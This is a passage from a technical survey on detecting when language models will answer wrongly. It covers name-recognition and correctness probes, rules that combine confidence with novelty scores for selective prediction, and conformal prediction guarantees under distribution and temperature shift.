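The default refusal can also switch off when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the features that had blocked the refusal for Jordan were weakly active for Karpathy. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

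This is a plausible explanation of how a familiar subject can lead to a confident error, but the evidence comes from a handful of prompts. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

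Some models don't refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which refused to answer 147 of them. All 147 were about events after its training data ended. It attempted the other questions, including the obscure ones, most of which it got wrong.

Kazei also steered this model towards and away from refusal. Pushing it away from refusal turned 23 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 28 of 30 right answers stayed right. Pushing it towards refusal made 29 of 30 wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 9 of the replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. The steering direction therefore controls how a reply begins and has little effect on whether the model has the fact.

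### Recognition in four Polish models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measures recognition and correctness on the same names. It tests four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category has 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt asks in Polish who or what the name refers to and requests a one-sentence answer.

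Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt. One approach was to train a probe on them. Another was to measure how widely activity spreads over a layer's neurons, which needs no training except for a choice of layer. If *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, its share of the activity is

*pᵢ* = *aᵢ*² / Σ *aⱼ*²

and the *inverse participation ratio* is Σ *pᵢ*². Four neurons with activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have a ratio of 0.58, while four equal activations give 0.25. A higher ratio means that fewer neurons account for most of the activity, as tended to happen with famous names. The study also used the entropy of the shares.

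The better of these two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and kind of subject. The trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures, but repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels rarely gave more than about 0.71 for the spread measures. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half the athletes and tested it on the other half, the average AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97.

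Invented names might also look odd because they are unusual strings of letters. Spread separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. The models should have known almost nothing about either group, so the wording of the names probably matters somewhat. The wording can't explain the main result, because famous and obscure athletes both have real names and the AUROC for separating them was 0.97 to 1.00.

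A recognition signal in a model's activations can be used to detect whether the subject of a question is unfamiliar relative to the pretraining corpus. This avoids searching the corpus, but it can't reliably distinguish an obscure person from one who doesn't exist.

### Right answers about famous athletes

Brzezinka also sampled five answers for each athlete's name and had another language model grade them. An athlete counted as fully right only if all five answers passed. The lenient grader accepted omissions and cut-off answers but rejected major invented achievements. The table compares these counts with how well two scores separated famous athletes from invented ones.

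| Model size | AUROC, activation spread | AUROC, semantic entropy | Fully right, strict | Fully right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.778 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.759 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 0.711 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.832 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost as well as the largest, but it never gave five fully right answers about any of them. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then add a world championship he never won. The strict counts are somewhat too low, because the grader also failed answers that hit the length limit.

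The rising counts compare accuracy across models, while a correctness predictor has to rank one model's answers, so the counts don't by themselves show that recognition predicts correctness poorly. A more direct test is whether the activations separate the famous athletes a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. Brzezinka tried this with three lenient grading thresholds for each model. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and threshold had at least eight athletes in both groups. In these combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.584 to 0.929 for the probe and from 0.68 to 0.78 for the better spread measure. With only 42 athletes, shuffled labels could give 0.67 to 0.82, so most of these results could be chance. The 0.929 came from the largest model and may be a real signal, but it is based on nine athletes with wrong answers.

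Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy is worse at detecting recognition but better at predicting correctness, where its AUROC reached 0.872 for the largest model. But its correctness test included all 126 athletes, 84 of whom were obscure or invented. If the model described none of those 84 correctly, a detector that could only separate them perfectly from the famous athletes would have an AUROC of 0.89. The test therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy can find errors about famous people. The test used only five samples per name, and more might have improved semantic entropy's performance.

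### Recognising a name and declining to answer

The Bielik models almost never refused or hedged, despite the difference in their activations. Of the 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was hedged. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged abstention, but Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, often refused when given the same prompt. It refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B didn't refuse all five times for any athlete.

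Gemma also recognised the Polish names less well. The average AUROC for separating famous from invented names was 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger. Both models did worst on athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. By the strict standard, the two models correctly described only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes, so a name that counts as famous in the dataset may be fairly unfamiliar to Gemma.

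In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka replaced the three groups with 1,200 real subjects at ten levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented ones. Across twelve models, a probe's recognition score rose clearly with popularity only in the models with extensive Polish training. Two comparisons between a base model and a version trained further on Polish text suggest that the training caused this. The rank correlation between recognition score and page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

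Recognition carried some information about correctness. Bielik's 11-billion-parameter model answered 6% of questions correctly at the lowest level of popularity and 68% at the highest. The recognition score helped predict errors even after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the kind of subject, although Brzezinka treats this question as open elsewhere in the paper. On average, detectors that examined the answer predicted errors better than the recognition score did.

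The follow-up also tested whether recognition could control refusals. Steering one layer of Gemma-4-12B raised its refusal rate on famous names from 24% to 100% and lowered it on unknown names from 73% to zero. Steering doesn't supply the missing facts about unknown people, so the model would mostly invent its answers about them.

Both studies have one author, use mostly Polish names, and test models of at most 14 billion parameters. The first used Claude models for all its grading. In the second, a GPT model regraded a fifth of the answers and agreed with Claude on about 90%. Famous and invented names are also easy to tell apart, so the results may exaggerate how well recognition would work on ordinary questions, where most subjects are real but less famous.

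### What a question-only probe picks up

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found better evidence that activations can predict correctness. On trivia, a text classifier mostly beat their question-only probe. Such a classifier can learn which topics a model often gets wrong without access to its activations. When they applied both to other kinds of question without retraining, the probe usually did much better. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their six models.

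| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| School maths problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The probe must have picked up something about the model that the text classifier missed. Some of this could be recognition, since a model is more likely to know the birth year of a person it recognises. The most extreme scores for one model fit that explanation. Its highest-scoring right answers included those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its highest-scoring wrong answers included one about the writer A. A. Milne, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" clustered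 at the low end of the scale.

Recognising a name can't explain the result on simple arithmetic, although small sums may also be more familiar than large ones. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the smaller datasets, most of the directions were nearly at right angles to one another. They infer that some probes learned cues specific to one dataset instead of a general sign of correctness.

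Kazei's study helps measure this problem by comparing each probe with the best of four baselines that use only the question's text, topic and expected difficulty. On the 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, and 2.5 points less accurately when all the questions were obscure. The model's activations were more useful for predicting whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer, with an advantage of 7.4 points.

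The results depended heavily on the model. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A larger Qwen model gained only 5.8, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Llama's probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei applied it to another dataset, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma largely failed to transfer. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly. This might have made correctness easier to read from its activations, but Kazei didn't test that.

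Further evidence comes from tasks other than recalling facts. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. However, length is a weak baseline, and a text classifier might have done better.

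Researchers can rule out recognition completely by comparing two answers to the same question, since the subject is equally familiar in both cases. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations still carry some signal about correctness in such a comparison. It tested a model that reuses the same layers several times, using a probe that read the activations 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. Among 412 attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer, 45 of which ended up wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the visible text. Across different questions, though, a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the text did about as well as the probe.

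### Checking whether the model ran the right computation

Most probes can use any pattern that happens to accompany right answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a model had carried out the steps that normally lead it to a right answer. If it has, unfamiliar wording shouldn't matter much.

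One of their tasks asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. To answer, the model has to compare the price with both limits. The researchers first find the part of the hidden state that holds an intermediate result of this kind. They do so by swapping that part between pairs of prompts and adjusting its location until the answers change as the algorithm predicts. If *Q* picks out this part of the state, a swap produces

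*r*ₙₑw = (*I* − *QᵀQ*) *r*₁ + *QᵀQ* *r*₂

The new state keeps everything from the first prompt's state *r*₁ except the intermediate result, which comes from the second prompt's state *r*₂.

To score a new prompt, the system copies the model's intermediate result for that prompt into several old prompts that the model answered correctly, then checks how often they produce the new prompt's answer. Suppose the model says "Yes" to a question about a price in lira. If copying its intermediate result into ten correctly answered questions about dollars gives "Yes" nine times, the score is 0.9. If it gives "Yes" only five times, the original answer probably depended on something other than the comparison. Huang, Tao and colleagues call this method *counterfactual simulation*.

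The test used Llama 3 8B Instruct, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows some of the AUROCs after changes to prompt details that shouldn't affect the answer. For answer probability, it shows the best of the four versions tested.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Answer probability | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
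| Choosing the right name in a sentence, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new example questions | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.955 on the price task before the currency changed. It had evidently relied on features of the original prompts that didn't carry over to the new currency. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests, although answer probability did clearly better on the longer instructions.

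Their second method, *value probing*, trains a classifier to read the intermediate result and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. It takes less computation and requires no examples of wrong answers, but it was usually less accurate.

These methods depend on knowing how the model solves a task. That is feasible for comparing prices but harder for MMLU, whose subjects range from law to abstract algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. On unaltered MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for answer probability. It also multiplies the computation by the number of old prompts used in the check. The unfamiliar inputs were variations on known tasks, so the results don't show how the method would handle an entirely new task.

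A model can run its usual steps and still give a false answer. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on associations with the subject, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace, arise from much the same recall process as right answers, so counterfactual simulation might wrongly predict that they are correct.

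## Rules that combine the two signals

A system can compute a correctness score and a novelty score for the same input and use both to decide whether to answer. It then needs a rule for inputs where the scores disagree or where both raise slight doubt.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two classes on a line to show why neither score can replace the other. If the classes have centres at −2 and 2 and a variance of 1, most errors occur near 0, where the classes overlap and the top probability is about 0.5. At 2, the top probability is above 0.999. It is even higher at 10, far from nearly all the training data, because a point there is vastly more likely to come from the class centred on 2 than from the other class. MaxProb therefore rejects the points near 0 and accepts the outlier at 10. A novelty detector can catch the outlier but is unlikely to reject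 the points near 0, because they are ordinary training data.

Methods designed to improve novelty detection can be worse at finding errors. In the same paper, MaxProb found errors on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an AUROC of 0.849. Six novelty-detection methods scored between 0.690 and 0.838 on the same task with the same kind of network.

### The best rule for a classifier

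Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, work out the best possible rule for a classifier that receives both familiar and novel inputs. They assign three costs:

- Rejecting a familiar input costs *c*ᵢₙ.
- Accepting a novel input costs *c*ₒᵤₜ, whatever the classifier answers.
- Accepting a familiar input and answering it wrongly costs 1 − *c*ᵢₙ − *c*ₒᵤₜ.

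Let *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) be the probability density of familiar inputs at *x*, and *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*) the density of novel ones. If the classifier picks the most likely label, its chance of being wrong on a familiar input is 1 − max *P*(*y* | *x*). Accepting *x* then adds

(1 − *c*ᵢₙ − *c*ₒᵤₜ) × *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) × (1 − max *P*(*y* | *x*)) + *c*ₒᵤₜ × *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*)

to the average cost, while rejecting it adds *c*ᵢₙ × *p*ᵢₙ(*x*). The system should reject whenever accepting costs more. Dividing both sides by *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) gives the rule. Reject when

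(1 − *c*ᵢₙ − *c*ₒᵤₜ)(1 − max *P*(*y* | *x*)) + *c*ₒᵤₜ × *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*)/*p*ᵢₙ(*x*) > *c*ᵢₙ

The left side adds a penalty for likely error to a penalty for likely novelty. The density ratio *p*ₒᵤₜ/*p*ᵢₙ is 3 if novel inputs are three times as dense as familiar ones at *x*. The rule always rejects an input that could not have come from the familiar distribution.

Setting *c*ₒᵤₜ to zero removes the novelty penalty and leaves *Chow's rule*, the classic rule for selective prediction, which rejects an input when 1 − max *P*(*y* | *x*) exceeds *c*ᵢₙ/(1 − *c*ᵢₙ). With *c*ᵢₙ = 0.2, it rejects any input whose top probability is below 0.75. If *c*ᵢₙ and *c*ₒᵤₜ add up to 1, errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty, and the system rejects when the density ratio exceeds *c*ᵢₙ/(1 − *c*ᵢₙ), which is pure novelty detection.

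The table applies the full rule to four invented inputs, with both costs set to 0.2. An error then costs 0.6, and the system rejects when the total exceeds 0.2.

| Input | Top probability | Density ratio | Error penalty | Novelty penalty | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Accept |
| Familiar and ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.29 | Reject |
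| Novel, answered confidently | 0.95 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.63 | Reject |
| Familiar, answered confidently but wrongly | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Accept |

The joint rule rejects both the novel input, which Chow's rule alone would have accepted, and the ambiguous input, which novelty detection alone would have accepted. It still accepts the confident error on a familiar input. That input has the same two numbers as the clear input, so no rule based only on these numbers can separate them.

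The formula assumes that the top probability is accurate. If the classifier were wrong on 90% of inputs like the last one, the correct error penalty would be 0.54 and the rule would reject it. A model that has learned a myth still assigns it a high probability, and adding a novelty score doesn't correct that.

In effect, the rule is MaxProb with a threshold that rises with novelty. With these penalties, the top probability must be at least 0.70 when the density ratio is 0.1, and at least 0.83 when it is 0.5. When the ratio is above 1, no probability is high enough.

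### Estimating the density ratio

Few developers know what novel inputs their system will receive, so they can't compute *p*ₒᵤₜ directly. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) derive a similar rule, which also adds the chance of error to a multiple of the density ratio. They prove that no algorithm can learn the best rule from familiar data alone, however much there is, without some assumption about the distributions. The same familiar data is compatible with many kinds of novel input, each with a different best rule.

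Both papers therefore suggest collecting unlabelled inputs from the deployed system. Such a sample mixes familiar and novel inputs, but the mixture can still reveal the ratio. If a share *π* of the sample is familiar and an input is *m* times as dense in the sample as in the familiar data, then

*p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*)/*p*ᵢₙ(*x*) = (*m* − *π*)/(1 − *π*)

Suppose 90% of the sample is familiar (*π* = 0.9) and a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart gives an *m* of 1.2. The density ratio is then (1.2 − 0.9)/0.1, or 3. Small errors in *m* matter a great deal, because an *m* of 1.1 would give a ratio of 2. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate *π* from inputs that are certainly familiar, for which *p*ₒᵤₜ is zero and *m* therefore equals *π*.

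A developer without such a sample can use an existing novelty score instead of the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with the overall size of an image's activation vector and with the residual, their name for the part of the vector outside the main directions of the training data. They also tested SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies its two scores instead of adding them. The table shows some of the areas under their joint risk curve, where lower is better. Half the test images were novel, and accepting one counted three times as much as a wrong answer on a familiar image.

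| Rule | CIFAR-100 with house numbers | CIFAR-100 with textures | ImageNet with faces | ImageNet with textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb alone | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| SIRC, vector size | 0.295 | 0.325 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.270 | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.219 |
| Joint rule, vector size | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.270 |
| Joint rule, residual | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.145 | 0.252 |

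Versions of the joint rule had the best result in three of the four columns and the worst in three. With vector size as its novelty score, the rule beat MaxProb on all five novel datasets paired with CIFAR-100 but lost to it on all eight paired with ImageNet. The rule is optimal only if its inputs are accurate, and a bad novelty score can make it reject good answers. An operator who doesn't know what novel inputs to expect can't tell in advance which novelty score will work.

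### Two thresholds

A simpler way to combine the scores is to give each its own threshold and accept only inputs that pass both. Li, Sha and colleagues propose two metrics for such systems. The first, *DS-F1* (for "double scoring"), balances precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and answered correctly, against recall, the number of those inputs divided by the number of familiar inputs:

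F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system receives 100 familiar and 100 novel inputs. It accepts 60 right answers and 5 wrong answers on the familiar inputs, and 15 answers on the novel ones. Precision is 60/80, recall is 60/100, and F1 is 0.67. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

The other metric, *DS-AURC*, is the area under a risk–coverage curve. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so the metric uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level of coverage.

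Adding a second score to a system can't worsen its result on either metric, because a low enough second threshold rejects nothing. Some improvement is therefore automatic, so the size of the improvement is more informative. That size depended on how different the novel images were from the familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, adding the best novelty score to MaxProb reduced the area from 0.202 to 0.196 when the novel images were similar to the familiar ones, and from 0.368 to 0.313 when they were very different. The best novelty score for the very different images, which uses correlations among the network's activations, had an area of 0.549 by itself. It was a very poor guide to which answers to accept, but it added information that MaxProb lacked.

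The same study tested the joint rule of Narasimhan and colleagues and found much smaller gains. On CIFAR-100 with similar novel images, the version based on vector size had an area of 0.203, the same as MaxProb. The network, novel images and penalties all differed from those in the original tests.

Both metrics use thresholds chosen with knowledge of the correct answers, which no operator has. In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using one collection of novel images, then applied them to familiar images mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100.

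| Score | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Novelty score | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Combining the two scores improved results, but by less than choosing the right thresholds would have. Either score alone, with its best threshold, did better than both scores together with thresholds chosen on the wrong data. The best threshold for MaxProb fell from 0.927 to 0.371 when the novel images changed.

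A pair of thresholds also treats borderline inputs differently from the joint rule. An input with a top probability of 0.75 and a density ratio of 0.4 would pass separate limits of 0.70 and 0.9. The joint rule in the earlier example rejects it because the input's two penalties, though small, add up to too much (0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23).

### When novel questions have right answers

The joint rule and the two-threshold metrics count every accepted novel input as a mistake, which doesn't suit a general assistant. In the table of four inputs, the rule rejects the novel one even if the model would answer 95% of such inputs correctly.

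If only wrong answers do harm, the system needs the probability that its answer is right under the conditions in which people actually use it. Novelty then becomes one piece of evidence about that probability. Suppose answers at a given confidence are right with probability *a* on familiar inputs and *b* on novel ones, and a detector gives the input a probability *q* of being novel. If the detector's estimate carries no other information about correctness, the answer is right with probability

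(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

When MaxProb was 0.6, for example, Kamath and colleagues' reading model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on questions from other sources. If a detector gives a question a 25% chance of coming from another source, the answer has a 71% chance of being right. If the detector gives it a 90% chance, the answer has about a 49% chance of being right. A system that requires at least a 70% chance of being right would accept the first answer and reject the second, although MaxProb is the same for both.

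This is Chow's rule with a better estimate of the probability. If novel inputs have no right answer, *b* is zero, and the system rejects anything that is probably novel. If the model does equally well on both kinds, *a* equals *b* and novelty has no effect. Ren, Luo and colleagues' translation model handled legal texts better than text like its training data, so for those texts *b* would be higher than *a*, and evidence of novelty should have raised confidence.

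However, a developer needs graded answers to unfamiliar questions to estimate *b*. Kamath and colleagues used a second collection of questions for their calibrator, but an estimate from that collection could be wrong for a third collection.

### Choosing which summaries to show

Ren, Luo and colleagues tested a combined score on their BBC-trained summariser in a task they call *selective generation*. The system estimates the quality of each summary and withholds those with low estimates, wherever the article came from, so a novel article does not count as a failure in itself.

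Ren, Luo and colleagues took 100 texts each from BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories, and chats. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the median rating was its quality. The researchers compared each score with quality using *Kendall's rank correlation*, which is the share of summary pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

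Two rules combine perplexity with relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). One adds their percentile ranks, so a summary with higher perplexity than 40% of the others and higher RMD than 90% of them scores 130. The other is a linear regression, fitted to a tenth of the data, that predicts quality as measured by word overlap. The table also includes a separate model that judges whether the article supports the summary. A positive figure means the score correctly predicts quality.

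| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| RMD of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Separate support model | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and RMD, percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and RMD, regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Perplexity correlated moderately with summary quality on BBC articles, but its correlation on chats was only 0.068. RMD's correlation with quality on BBC articles was only 0.053. With 100 summaries, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.13 in either direction, so neither 0.068 nor 0.053 is distinguishable from zero.

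RMD does so much better on the pooled data because pooling adds comparisons between summaries from different sources. These make up 60,000 of the 79,800 pairs that can be formed from the 400 summaries. Average summary quality varied widely between sources and was much lower for chats than for BBC articles, so a score that depends only on the source can put most pairs in the right order. If RMD was as weak within the other sources as it was within the BBC, the pairs from different sources account for nearly all of the 0.385.

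This is useful if users send the system such a mixture. But each source supplied a quarter of the test articles, and few deployed systems receive inputs in those proportions. If 95% of the articles came from the BBC and 5% from chats, fewer than 10% of the pairs would contain articles from different sources. Perplexity would then matter much more than RMD.

The combination is useful mainly because it does reasonably well on both BBC articles alone and the mixture. It lost little performance on BBC articles and beat both of its components on the mixture. The support model was clearly better on BBC articles alone, but it takes much more computation.

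Ren, Luo and colleagues withheld summaries in order of the combined percentile score, starting with those of Reddit stories and chats. Almost all the BBC and CNN summaries were kept until 30% of the total had been withheld. In translation, they used the same kind of score and withheld religious texts, Reddit comments and film subtitles first, correctly keeping the legal texts until near the end.

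For translation, combining the two signals raised the correlation with automatic quality scores even on familiar text, from 0.309 to 0.321. On all sources together, the correlation rose from 0.286 to 0.361.

Ren, Luo and colleagues found that perplexity's correlation with quality shrank steadily as the novelty score rose. A rule that relied less on perplexity for unfamiliar articles might therefore work better than their two combinations, which give perplexity the same weight for every input.

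### Adding a second correctness signal

A second correctness signal may help catch confident errors on familiar questions, where novelty doesn't help. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* uses logistic regression to combine an entropy score and a probe's output into one risk score. The probe predicts correctness from the model's activations on the question.

Semantic entropy and the probe's scores overlapped only partly on trivia questions, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy did better for Llama (AUROC 0.884 against 0.813), and the probe did better for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844). Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave those answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

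The paper also checks whether each system keeps to a chosen error rate. The researchers picked the loosest threshold that met the target on one set of questions, then measured the error rate on another set from the same source. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy scores missed strict targets by a wide margin, and adding the probe brought the error rate closer to the target. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a system that answers nothing is recorded as having the model's overall error rate. On the hardest questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help.

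### Error guarantees need representative data

Even a threshold that works perfectly on test questions may fail when users ask different kinds of questions. *Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right answer. This guarantee explicitly depends on users' questions being similar to those used to calibrate the method.

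Suppose a developer wants the set of returned options to include the right answer 90% of the time on multiple-choice questions. The developer runs the model on 99 graded questions, notes the probability it gives to each right option, and finds the tenth-lowest value, say 0.2. For a new question, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the four options 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. A cautious system might answer only when the set contains one option.

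If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the cutoff 10% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, as long as the new question is interchangeable with the old ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for selective prediction depends on a similar condition.

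In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that include the right answer. *Inclusion rate* is a clearer name, because "coverage" can also mean the share of inputs that a system answers. The guaranteed rate is an average over all inputs. If 90% of questions are familiar and 10% are novel, inclusion rates of 95% and 45% still average 90%.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set the cutoff on one subject from the MMLU exam questions and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Each of the 16 open models fell well short of the 90% target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

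The remedy also uses the density ratio, but to reweight the graded questions instead of rejecting inputs. A classifier learns to tell the graded questions from a batch of unlabelled deployment prompts, and graded questions that resemble the deployment prompts get more weight. Suppose the developer has graded 900 history questions and 100 law questions, but half of the users' questions are about law. Each law question gets a weight of 50%/10%, or 5, and each history question gets 50%/90%, or 0.56. Reweighting leaves the 1,000 questions with only as much information as about 360 equally weighted ones. To allow for this, the method adds an imaginary question that the model gets as wrong as possible, with as much weight as the heaviest real one. This makes the sets larger when few graded questions resemble the deployment prompts.

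Reweighting raised the median inclusion rate for every model and helped most where the ordinary method had done worst. It also made the sets modestly larger. It doesn't fully restore the guarantee, and the shortfall can still be large if the model behaves differently on the new subject than on the graded questions that most resemble it. The method also needs a batch of deployment prompts before it can set the cutoff, so it can't handle the first unusual question that arrives.

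### What a novelty flag adds to a guarantee

A novelty flag can limit errors by stopping a system from applying a threshold to unfamiliar inputs when nobody has tested the threshold on them. Suppose a system is guaranteed to get at most 10% of its answers to familiar questions wrong. Without the flag, it answers 900 familiar questions and 100 novel ones. If it gets every novel question wrong, its overall error rate could be as high as (90 + 100)/1,000, or 19%.

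If the system also declines every question flagged by a detector that catches 95% of the novel questions and 5% of the familiar ones, it answers 855 familiar questions and 5 novel ones. Its worst-case error rate is then (85.5 + 5)/860, or 10.5%. The developer has to run the same detector over the graded questions before setting the threshold, because the familiar questions that remain might be harder than average.

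A weaker detector protects less. If it catches only 40% of the novel questions, the worst case is 15.9%. Either way, the flag also discards some right answers.

Some changes break a guarantee without making the input look any different. For example, an election can change the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" A model trained before the election can then be confidently wrong, even if the same question appears word for word in the graded data.

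The model's settings can change too. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied numerical precision, which operators often lower to save memory, and *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before softmax.

If three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives them probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A cutoff of 0.2 would include two options at the higher temperature and one at the lower. Lowering the temperature therefore removes the second option from the set, even if it is right, although the model's ranking of the options hasn't changed.

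Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with a target inclusion rate of 90%. The models ran at low precision and a temperature of 0.5. The inclusion rate averaged 90.2% when the models had also answered the graded questions at those settings, but 63.9% when they had answered them at other settings, with a low of 50.8%. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary instead.

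A detector that reads only the question can't pick up any of this. Even one that reads the model's activations on the question would miss a change of temperature, which affects only the final step from logits to probabilities. Doula and Mühlhäuser test a remedy that sets a separate cutoff for each combination of settings and uses the most cautious one. This restores the guarantee for every combination the developer has tried, as long as the questions still resemble the graded ones, but it produces larger sets.
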